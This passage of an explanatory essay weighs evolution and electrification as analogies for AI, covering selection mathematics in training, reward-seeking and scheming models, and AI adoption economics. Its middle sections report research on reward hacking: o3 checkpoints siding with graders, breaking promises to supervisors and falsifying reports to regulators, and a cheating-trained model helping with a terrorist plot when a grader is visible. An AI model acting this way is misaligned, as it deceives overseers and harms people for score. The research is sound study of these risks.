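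Mowshowitz thinks this standard of evidence would rule out almost every argument from past cases, since the exact mechanism behind a past case rarely applies in the present. Mowshowitz also argues that if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop and people had consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible, everyone would count that as a reason to worry less about AI. On this argument, what actually happened must be some reason to worry more.

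The logic is sound, but the reason it gives to expect a leap in AI's abilities may be very weak. Suppose that, before considering human history, someone gives such a leap a 50% chance. If Pope's account is correct, the human leap was bound to happen whatever AI is like. If it is wrong, suppose the human leap had an 80% chance in a world where AI will leap too and a 40% chance in a world where it won't. Someone 90% confident in Pope's account should then move from 50% to 51%, while someone 30% confident should move to about 60%. Pope's claim of "no evidence" is too strong, but the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on whether Pope has explained the human leap correctly.

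Other critics think nobody understands the history of culture well enough to say. Animals could pass on what they learned long before people existed, through teaching and imitation. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do it. If passing on more was so useful, it is odd that no earlier species did so. Perhaps culture itself began to evolve, as ideas spread between brains and people discovered fire, language and trade. The leap would then have come from these discoveries, and nobody can rule out that AI systems will make such discoveries too. As one reader objected, speech conveys far more than imitation, so Pope's account survives this criticism, but it is still one of several.

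But ignorance about the cause doesn't help people who predict a leap, because Bartha's test requires them to state what produced the result in the source. If nobody knows, the analogy gives them no basis for expecting the same result in AI. Pope at least identifies a critical factor, the loss of learning at death, so we can ask whether AI has a counterpart.

AI systems may lose a great deal of what they learn across millions of users. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the language models of 2024 to people with a form of amnesia, who remember events up to a certain date but not what someone told them yesterday. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it works out in one conversation is missing from the next unless a program saves notes or the developers use the conversation for training. Pope mentions two other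 ways AI might speed up, by doing AI research and by seeking out its own training data, and expects both to be more gradual than the human leap. Developers could measure how much learning is lost by giving two copies of a system the same work, letting only one keep its lessons, and comparing how fast they improve.

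## Does the mathematics of selection describe AI training, and has it been tested?

People on both sides of the argument about human evolution accept that natural selection and AI training both make whatever succeeds more frequent. Biologists have an exact equation for how selection changes a population, which George Price published in 1970. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for language models in reinforcement learning. But the equation holds for any population that changes, so the match alone doesn't show that evolution is a good source for predictions about AI, and it is no evidence about what an AI system will aim at. Predicting that requires a model with further assumptions, which could be wrong.

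### The Price equation

Suppose a population consists of several types. Type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population and has a trait with value zᵢ. The trait could be a height in centimetres, or simply 1 for animals with a certain marking and 0 for the rest. Let wᵢ be the type's relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the population's average, so that w averages 1. The type's offspring then make up a fraction qᵢwᵢ of the next generation. If their trait differs from their parents' by Δzᵢ, the new average is

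Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ)

where Σ means adding up over all the types. The old average was Σ qᵢzᵢ, so the change in the average is

Δz̄ = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ) + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since w averages 1, the part in brackets is the covariance of fitness and the trait. This gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

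E stands for an average over the original population. In words, the average of a trait changes by its covariance with relative fitness, plus a transmission term for offspring that differ from their parents.

For example, suppose 10% of the animals have the marking, and they leave twice as many offspring as the others. Average fitness is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, so relative fitness is 2/1.1 = 1.82 with the marking and 1/1.1 = 0.91 without it. The share of marked animals rises to 0.1 × 1.82, or 18.2%. The covariance is 0.182 − 0.1 = 0.082, which equals the rise. If 5% of the marked animals' offspring lack the marking, the transmission term is −0.05 × 0.182, or about −0.009, and the share rises to 17.3% instead.

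The derivation uses only the definition of an average and nothing about genes or animals, so Soubki and colleagues could treat each possible answer to each prompt as a member of a population. An answer's frequency is the probability that the language model gives it, and its relative fitness is that probability after a training step divided by the probability before. If a model opens 10% of its answers with a compliment, and a training step doubles the weight of those answers relative to the rest, the share again rises to 18.2%. The transmission term is zero because an answer that opens with a compliment does so whichever version of the model produces it.

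### Traits that nobody rewarded

The covariance can be positive for a trait that plays no part in the reward. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in AI training *trait hitchhiking*.

They produced it in a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice sums with four options, and each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the suggestion had almost no effect on the trained model's answers. Following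 a suggestion that is right 25% of the time earns no more reward than guessing at random.

Soubki and colleagues also estimated the covariance at each training step and added up the estimates. The total came within 0.033 of the change they measured directly, on a scale where 1 means the model follows every wrong suggestion. In another experiment, they tracked 15 internal features of a larger model, and the correlation between the estimated and measured changes was 0.98.

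This agreement confirms that they sampled enough answers, but the test could not have refuted the equation. They calculated each answer's fitness using its probability after the training step, so the estimate already contained the result. They say that the equation is a way of accounting for changes and that forecasting them would require further assumptions. The finding that a model rewarded for correct sums learned to follow bad suggestions, which does not depend on the Price equation, is more informative.

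### One formula for selection and gradient descent

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has taken the equation much further. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives from it a formula that covers natural selection and most of the methods people use to train neural networks:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a trait or parameter. The force f is the slope of performance, or how fast performance improves as θ increases. The metric M determines how far a given slope moves θ. The bias b covers changes that do not come from the current slope, and ξ is random noise that averages zero.

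In the example of the marked animals, f is the difference in relative fitness between animals with and without the marking, 1.82 − 0.91 = 0.91. M is the variance of the trait, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Their product is 0.082, the same rise as before.

Newton's method, a standard way to find the lowest point of a curve, has a different M. Suppose the error is (θ − 3)² and θ starts at 0, where the error falls at a rate of 6 per unit of θ. The curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes, is 2. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, so M is 1/2, and one step moves θ by 3 to the lowest point. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 has an M of 0.1, and its first step moves θ by 0.6.

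Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from a random batch of examples, which adds the noise ξ. Adam, which many developers use for large networks, also keeps a running average of past slopes. This average gives the updates momentum, which is part of b. Adam also adjusts M separately for each parameter, based on the size of its recent slopes.

Frank writes that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis". No experiment could refute it, because M, b and ξ can take whatever values a particular process gives them. Training runs that produce honest systems and runs that produce deceptive ones both satisfy the formula. Newman's objection applies here too, since a match in form that almost anything could satisfy carries very little information. The fact that evolution and gradient descent share this formula is therefore not yet an argument that AI systems will acquire unintended aims.

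The formula is more useful for finding where two processes differ. Selection can act only on the variation a population has, so its M is large for common variants and small for rare ones. An engineer can choose a different M, which affects how quickly a rare behaviour spreads.

### Why rare behaviours spread more slowly in training

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action a system might take. Suppose a system chooses between action A, which earns a reward of 1, and action B, which earns 0, and it currently chooses A 10% of the time. A softmax policy calculates these probabilities from a score for each action. With two actions, only the difference between the scores matters. If this difference is x, the probability of A is

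p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The average reward equals p, and its slope with respect to x is p(1 − p), or 0.09. Plain policy gradient, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, adds this slope to x when the learning rate is 1. Increasing x by 0.09 raises p by about 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.0081.

The natural gradient divides the slope by the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a change in x alters the policy. For this policy, the Fisher information is also p(1 − p), so x rises by 0.09/0.09 = 1. To first order, p then rises by 0.09, about eleven times as much as with the plain gradient.

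Selection has the same form as the natural gradient. When fitness differs only slightly between two types, the share p of the fitter one grows by p(1 − p) times the difference. The match is also exact for larger steps. Raising x by 1 takes p from 10% to 23.2%, and so does one generation of selection in which A is e (about 2.72) times as fit as B. Soubki and colleagues credit Raab and colleagues with connecting this kind of selection to the natural gradient in 2022. The plain gradient also depends on an arbitrary choice between adjusting the two scores separately and adjusting their difference. Adjusting them separately doubles the plain gradient's step to 0.0162, while the natural gradient still gives 0.09.

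The gap between the two methods widens as the better action gets rarer:

| Probability of A | Rise with plain gradient | Rise with natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Raising the probability of the better action from 0.1% to 10% takes about five steps with the natural gradient and about a thousand with the plain gradient. Both methods favour the better action, but anyone who used a rate from biology to predict the speed of training could be badly wrong.

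Training methods for language models fall in between. Soubki and colleagues used one called GRPO, which makes several attempts at each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. In large groups, this would raise the step for a behaviour with a probability of 10% from 0.0081 to about 0.027. But with eight attempts per group, a behaviour with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than one group in a hundred, and the reward can't reinforce it in the others.

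### Which aims does the reward favour?

The behavioural selection model applies selection to a system's reasons for acting as well as to its actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* summarises it. A pattern of reasoning spreads during training if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, and several very different patterns could do this. Consider a coding system that gets its reward for passing tests:

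- A *fitness-seeker* cares about the score itself, or about something closely connected to it, such as being the version that developers deploy.
- A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and passes the tests so that it will be in a position to pursue that goal later.
- A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives that together produce high scores.

All of them could pass the tests about equally often, so the reward can't determine which one emerges. Redwood Research suggests that a single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage, because training reinforces it in more situations than it would a narrow motive. A schemer has such a goal too, but it also needs to reason about why scoring well serves that goal. This extra reasoning doesn't change its behaviour in training, so it might fade and leave a fitness-seeker.

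This is a reasonable guess about what networks learn easily, but selection for high scores doesn't imply it. The model's implications are also less gloomy than they may look, because a system with the intended aims will score about as well as the others if the reward closely matches what developers intended.

A more basic criticism of selection arguments is that they compare finished strategies and ignore whether training can reach them. Training won't select the strategy with the highest reward if the system never tries it, or tries it so rarely that another one takes over first. Geodesic, a research group, illustrates this with a toy model in which early success leads to more success, so the strategy a system ends up with can depend on which ones it happened to explore first. Soubki and colleagues saw an extreme case in a simulation, where even a trait associated with high reward could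 not spread if none of the available outputs showed it.

The criticism defeats the claim that reward-seeking must appear because it scores well, but it doesn't show that training can't produce reward-seeking. Language models are trained on text about tests, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they may reason about these things at least occasionally from the start. A useful mathematical model would include how often they do.

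### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) proposes such a model. It divides a system's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get a high reward and those in which it doesn't. The average reward in one training environment, meaning one kind of task with its own scoring, is

J = pR + (1 − p)L

Here p is the probability that the system reasons about reward, R is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it relies on local skills learned for that environment. The difference R − L is the *skill gap*. *Learnability* is how fast a skill improves with use, and *transfer* is how much learning in one environment carries over to others.

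Suppose p starts at 1%, R at 0.6 and L at 0.4. Training then favours reward-seeking, but the system uses its local skill in 99 attempts out of 100, so L improves much faster than R. If L catches up with R before p has grown much, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare.

Training in many environments can change the outcome. As a simplified example, suppose that whatever the system learns about pleasing graders carries over completely from one environment to the next, while local skills don't carry over at all. If p starts at 1% and the system makes 100 attempts in each of 100 environments, each local skill gets 99 attempts' worth of practice. Reward-seeking gets one attempt's worth from each environment, or 100 in total, so it improves about as fast as any local skill. If p starts at 0.1%, this takes about 1,000 environments. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking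 also needs more environments to win when its starting probability is lower, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking holds only if reward-seeking helps on average at the start and transfers at least as well as local skills do. The model also assumes that both kinds of skill can eventually reach a perfect score, and that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the system when it does think about reward. The last assumption is unrealistic, since a system that has learned to program can use that skill for any purpose. According to *Physics of RL*, dropping this assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

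One reader objected that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably transfers well too. The model would apply to any skill that is useful in many environments, including skills that developers want. Varied training may therefore increase both reward-seeking and general competence, and the model doesn't predict which will have the larger effect on how a system behaves.

Variety may matter even more when total computing power is fixed, because adding environments then reduces the practice in each one. A million attempts allow 100,000 per environment if there are 10 environments, but only 100 if there are 10,000. A local skill then has little time to develop, while a general strategy still benefits from all million attempts.

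Unlike Frank's formula, the toy model makes a prediction that can fail. A developer could train two copies of a system at the same cost, one on a few environments and one on many, and measure how much each seeks reward. The toy model would be wrong if reward-seeking helped at first and transferred well, but the copy trained on many environments didn't seek reward more than the other. *Physics of RL* proposes starting with small language models, where researchers can set the skill gap and the starting probability themselves.

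### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Such a test requires a way to measure reward-seeking. This is difficult because whenever the grader (the program that scores a system's attempts) rewards what the developers want, a system that does what the grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two kinds of system apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

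Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and an OpenAI leadership that wants double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If each used the style that its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's. The documents never described an AI system following anyone's preference, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. The researchers put the preferences in training documents rather than in a prompt because a capable model might have recognised the prompt as a test and given the answer the testers seemed to want.

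They first checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right target in most comparisons, but did worse on the version trained to please users.

Then they applied it to four checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) of o3, an OpenAI model. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues made 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, and tested the copies on 14 coding tasks. On average, the tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader. In the other pairings, the tendency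 to side with one party over the other changed much less.

They also tested honesty. In one task, the system had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which makes gaps at different base rates easier to compare.

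| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise almost as often before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task did not make it dishonest. The 9% is striking because it suggests that the model would keep a promise mainly when it expected honesty to score well. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

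The gap between users and EU law, for instance, did not grow as much as the gaps involving the grader. They should have grown by about the same amount if the late checkpoint had simply become better at absorbing documents. However, the trend was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tasks, and all the checkpoints came from a single run. Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the number of environments, so they showed that reward-seeking increased during this run but not that the variety of environments caused the increase. Their method also can't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, because both would follow the grader while it has power over them.

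The starting model also seems to matter, which fits the criticism about reachable strategies. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model.

Reward-seeking may also be limited to one kind of situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. It then cheated and hacked in other graded tasks, but still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to help with the plot by telling it that a grader would score the answer and making the grader clearly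 visible. Reward-seeking that depends on the situation explains this pattern, while a general desire to cause harm would not.

### Goals learned in a maze

Researchers can repeat the whole training process many times with much smaller systems. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained systems to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. The network got a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. Some systems had one goal throughout, while others had a second stage of training with another goal, such as a black cross. The main analysis covered 108 systems. After training, Brown and Young put each system in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Many of the objects had colours or shapes that had never appeared in training.

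The systems' choices in these new mazes were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each system, and in about 90% of the held-back pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the system would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them.

To explain this, Brown and Young built a model in which a system assigns a value to each colour and shape. In the simplest version of the model, training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape equally until they add up to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4 and all values start at 0.

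| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After further training on a black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When the second stage begins, the cross shape already contributes 2, so black and cross need to rise by only 1 each. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. If the system then has to choose between a red ring and a black ring, the model predicts that it will choose red with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Someone who looked only at the last stage of training, when the goal was black, would expect it to choose the black ring.

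In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model has ten values for each system, while the network has 4.8 million parameters. Brown and Young fitted the model's settings to systems with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of systems with two. It did better than a version that used only the last stage. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order had only a modest effect overall.

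Unlike the Price equation, the model could have failed this test. The result also supports one part of the argument from human evolution, because an aim that a system acquired under earlier conditions persisted after those conditions ended. But Brown and Young used one kind of network, one kind of task and at most two stages, and trained each system only once. The second stage also gave the systems no reason to avoid red objects, so the experiment doesn't show how well developers could train away an unwanted aim.

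### How far do these results extend?

The systems that worry people most are more advanced than a maze-runner or a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (released in 2025). Drawing conclusions about them from the maze-runner or o3 runs into the extrapolator's circle. Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) breaks the problem into smaller ones by asking which causes of scheming larger-scale training will reduce and which it will make worse.

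Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase because developers are using more reinforcement learning and more capable models are better at working out how their graders operate. Anthropic has also written that reducing cheating in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. These are reasons to expect the o3 trend to continue unless developers' methods improve enough to offset it. Better graders would help, because there would be fewer cases in which scoring well differs from doing what developers want.

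Repeating the o3 measurement on each new generation of models would give better evidence than comparing an early and a late checkpoint of one run. If the preference for the grader shrank as reinforcement learning increased, the expectation would be wrong. Researchers could also track the skill gap and transfer, which would show whether the toy model correctly explains a change in reward-seeking. OpenAI or another developer would have to take part, because the method requires training the model further.

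However, measurement may become less reliable. Højmark and colleagues report a case in which a newer model, GPT-5.5, treated a stated conflict between users and the grader as a test and wrote code in the users' style. Training on documents is meant to avoid this problem, but nobody knows whether it will keep working on models that are better at noticing what their developers have done to them.

Redwood Research describes a related difficulty with honest tests, in which developers offer a system real control over its own reward inside an isolated computer. A system that seeks only a high current score should accept, which would reveal its reward-seeking early. But if developers then train the system until it passes, they may get one that still seeks a high score but no longer believes the offer, or one that gives up reward now to gain influence later. A low rate of reward-seeking on the test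 would be reassuring only if developers had not trained the system to pass it.

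## Does the slow spread of electricity show how fast AI will spread?

Even if a laboratory builds an AI system that could do most office work, the system's effect on the economy depends on how soon firms use it. People who expect adoption to take decades often cite the electric motor. American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but the big rise in factory productivity came in the 1920s.

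The economic historian Paul David made this history famous while trying to explain why productivity was growing so slowly as computers spread. David (1989) remarked that people in 1900 might have seen dynamos (electric generators) "everywhere but in the economic statistics". *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

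### Shafts, belts and motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts that ran under the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts connected them to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) collects estimates that turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

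Factory owners at first replaced only the engine. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. In the next system, *group drive*, each group of machines had a short shaft with its own motor, so one department could stop while the others worked. The last step was *unit drive*, with a separate motor on each machine and no shafts. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could pass overhead. New factories could be single-storey buildings with lighter walls.

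Using less fuel saved little money. Devine reports that group drive typically used 20 to 25% less coal, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production. If fuel was 2% of the cost, using a quarter less of it lowered the total by half a percent. The gains from rearranging the work were much larger. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. A 25% rise in output cuts the cost of each item, excluding materials, by a fifth.

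Owners were slow to take these gains because their old factories still worked, and David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that it did not pay to scrap them. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, since each motor had to be powerful enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, and firms built many new plants in the 1920s. Even so, one shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

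In the table, the shares come from horsepower figures by Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, and output per hour comes from Devine.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | 55% | 128 |
| 1929 | 82% | 220 |

Over the first two decades, the electric share rose by 50 percentage points and output per hour by 28%. In the third decade the share rose by only 27 points, but output per hour rose by 72%. This fits David's explanation, because many of the early motors were turning old shafts.

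The 1920s are an imperfect test of it, though, because David and Wright see a second cause of the surge, largely independent of electricity. The United States had closed itself to mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept their workers longer. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which compares individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, also finds large gains from electricity, but it stresses finance and infrastructure to explain why many owners didn't adopt it. An office doesn't need a new power line to start using a chatbot, so if missing power lines caused much of the delay, that part of the delay won't recur with AI.

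### Four stages

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI, like electricity, to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". They divide the process into four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, the first adoption of those products, and finally changes in organisations and laws. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan gives an example and a measure for each stage, and cites factory electrification as the precedent for the last. The electrical counterparts below come from Devine's history.

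| Stage | Electricity | AI | Measure for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | a reliable motor (1885) | language models | benchmarks |
| Products | motors for presses and looms | code editors with AI | studies of how much a product helps |
| Early adoption | a motor turning the old shafts | people making simple apps | surveys of use |
| Adaptation | factories laid out for unit drive | software tailored to each user | economic statistics |

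Narayanan and Kapoor think their forecast holds even if AI keeps improving, because the later stages have their own obstacles, which better models can't remove. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they give the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is well known.

The guide also says that "deployment is not diffusion". A developer can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. But the same example also suggests that AI could spread faster than electricity did. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically. OpenAI removed one obstacle, the need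 to choose from a menu, with a single release, whereas a motor manufacturer could not have rearranged its customers' factories overnight.

If the analogy with electricity holds, most of the gain from AI will come when users reorganise their work, and reorganising will take a long time. The evidence from factories supports the first point well, but the length of the delay depended on iron shafts, buildings and the price of power, and it has varied between technologies. An IMF (2025) magazine article describes the productivity gains from computing as unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early effect of steam. David also warned that the parallel between the computer and the dynamo has many limits if people take it literally.

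### A curve with an unknown ceiling

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with the logistic curve, which the pondweed followed as it filled its pond:

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here s is the share of possible users who have adopted by year t, K is the ceiling, r is the rate, and t₀ is the year adoption reaches half the ceiling. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years.

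For motors, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the shares for 1899 and 1929, has a growth rate of 0.15 a year and a midpoint of 1919, so it takes 29 years to go from 10% to 90%. The curve gives 51% for 1919 and 95% for 1939, while the true shares were 55% and 90%. That is a decent fit, but it uses a figure from near the end of the process.

A forecaster in 1909 would have found it harder to predict electricity's share in 1929. Fitting the curve to the shares for 1899 and 1909 with a ceiling of 100% gives a forecast of 94%. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 50%, perhaps because they expected steam to remain cheaper in large plants, would have predicted 49%. The actual share was between the two. The two curves differ by less than one percentage point in 1904, so a forecaster could hardly have used the record up to 1909 to choose between them.

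For AI, the ceiling is also the most disputed quantity. If K is the share of working hours in which AI can usefully take part, someone who expects machines to do every job would put it near 100%, far higher than someone who expects them only to draft emails. K may also rise with each new model, in which case a curve fitted to past adoption will underestimate future adoption.

The rate is easier to measure, provided people say what is spreading. The share of firms that use AI at all, the share of working hours that involve it and the share of output from work reorganised around it can grow at different rates. The horsepower figures resemble the share of working hours, because they measure how much work the motors could do rather than how many factories owned one.

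### Why productivity may dip first

None of these curves shows the effect on productivity. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models one reason official productivity figures may be misleading while a technology spreads. Firms have to invest in training, new procedures and redesigned products, and national accounts miss much of this investment.

Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves ten of them from making goods to redesigning how everyone works.

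| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers on the redesign | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods made | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% during the redesign. If statisticians counted the redesign as output worth ten units, it would not fall. Afterwards, measured productivity jumps by 28%, from 0.90 to 1.15, although the firm makes only 15% more than before the redesign. Part of that 15% is the return on the unrecorded investment. The figures are too low early on and grow too fast later, forming a J-shaped curve. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American data for the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software, the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official measure.

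Under the model, disappointing productivity figures don't show that gains will follow, because a firm that puts ten workers on a useless redesign has the same dip as a firm that puts ten workers on a useful one. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to record how many hours firms spend reorganising around AI, then check whether the firms that reorganised first become more productive than the rest. Firms could count those hours, but few surveys collect them.

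### What firms reported in 2026

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey, questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI. The executives themselves use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The average productivity gain was about 0.29%, according to Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*.

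A rough calculation connects use with productivity:

gain in productivity ≈ share of hours that involve AI × saving in each of those hours

According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours involve it, which raises productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%. These numbers imply that AI saves a quarter of each hour in which it is used. With the same saving, the 0.29% gain that executives reported would mean that workers use AI for about 1.2% of their hours, or 28 minutes of a 40-hour week. The survey and the slides therefore agree fairly well, although executives are partly guessing when they estimate their own firm's productivity.

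The share of firms using any AI may already be close to its ceiling. *High hopes*, an investment newsletter, reports from the same survey that the share in Britain rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% in January 2026. If it continued along a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it would pass 90% within three years. But executives across the four countries expect only 75% by then, according to ITPro's *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains*. The amount of time people spend using AI has much more room to grow, since only 7% of respondents reported more than five hours a week.

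Evidence of reorganised work is thinner. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey from August, reports that 40% of respondents from large organisations said their organisation was expanding its use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The rise among large organisations is similar to one that took electric motors about five years, from 25% of factory power in 1909 to 39% in 1914. The comparison overstates AI's progress, because an organisation can be "scaling" agents that do very little of its work. A better sign of changed work is that 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build its own.

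Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, reports somewhat more encouraging results. Between 2021 and 2025, higher AI adoption in European countries was associated with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. Small and medium-sized firms lagged in every country. Higher productivity may explain some of the adoption, since Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms are more likely to use AI in the first place.

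These data support the electricity forecast in that use is wide but the measured gain is tiny, as it was when factories used motors to turn their old shafts. They contradict it on the speed of first adoption. Most firms in four countries used some AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release, while American factories took 36 years from the first motor to get half their power from electricity. However, the measure closest to horsepower is the share of working hours that involve AI. That share is a few per cent, about the same as motors' share of factory horsepower in 1899. Surveys that repeat the question about hours every year would show whether the share grows at 0.15 a year or several times as fast.

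Executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is nearly five times the gain they reported for the last three, but less than half a percent a year. In American manufacturing, productivity grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. If the executives are right, AI will not bring comparable growth before 2029.

### Can AI do the redesigning itself?

The main reply is that AI can help firms reorganize to make use of it, which electric motors could not do. An AI system can study how a firm works, propose a better arrangement, write the software for it and train the staff. Reorganization, the slow step in the spread of electricity, would then be fast for AI. That difference would be a critical disanalogy in Bartha's terms.

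How much AI could shorten the delay depends on what causes it. Suppose reorganising an industry takes ten years: four to work out and learn the new methods, three for old equipment and contracts to run out, and three for regulators and unions to agree. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the total falls to 6.4 years. Making that part instantaneous would save only another five months. In an industry where methods and software take up eight of the ten years, the same tenfold speed-up cuts the total to 2.8 years. Software companies would therefore probably change much sooner than hospitals, and a single date for the whole economy would hide that difference.

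New firms make the speed of AI's spread harder to estimate, because they have no old equipment to replace or habits to unlearn. Much of the gain from electricity in the 1920s came with new factories. If founders can build companies around AI from the start, established firms may matter less, and the speed of change will depend on how quickly customers switch and new firms get licences.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better technical design can't overcome limits outside the system. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, though in 2025 they thought the field was far from that. METR's evidence of faster research at Anthropic weakens that judgement, but it comes from a firm whose staff build the tools they use.

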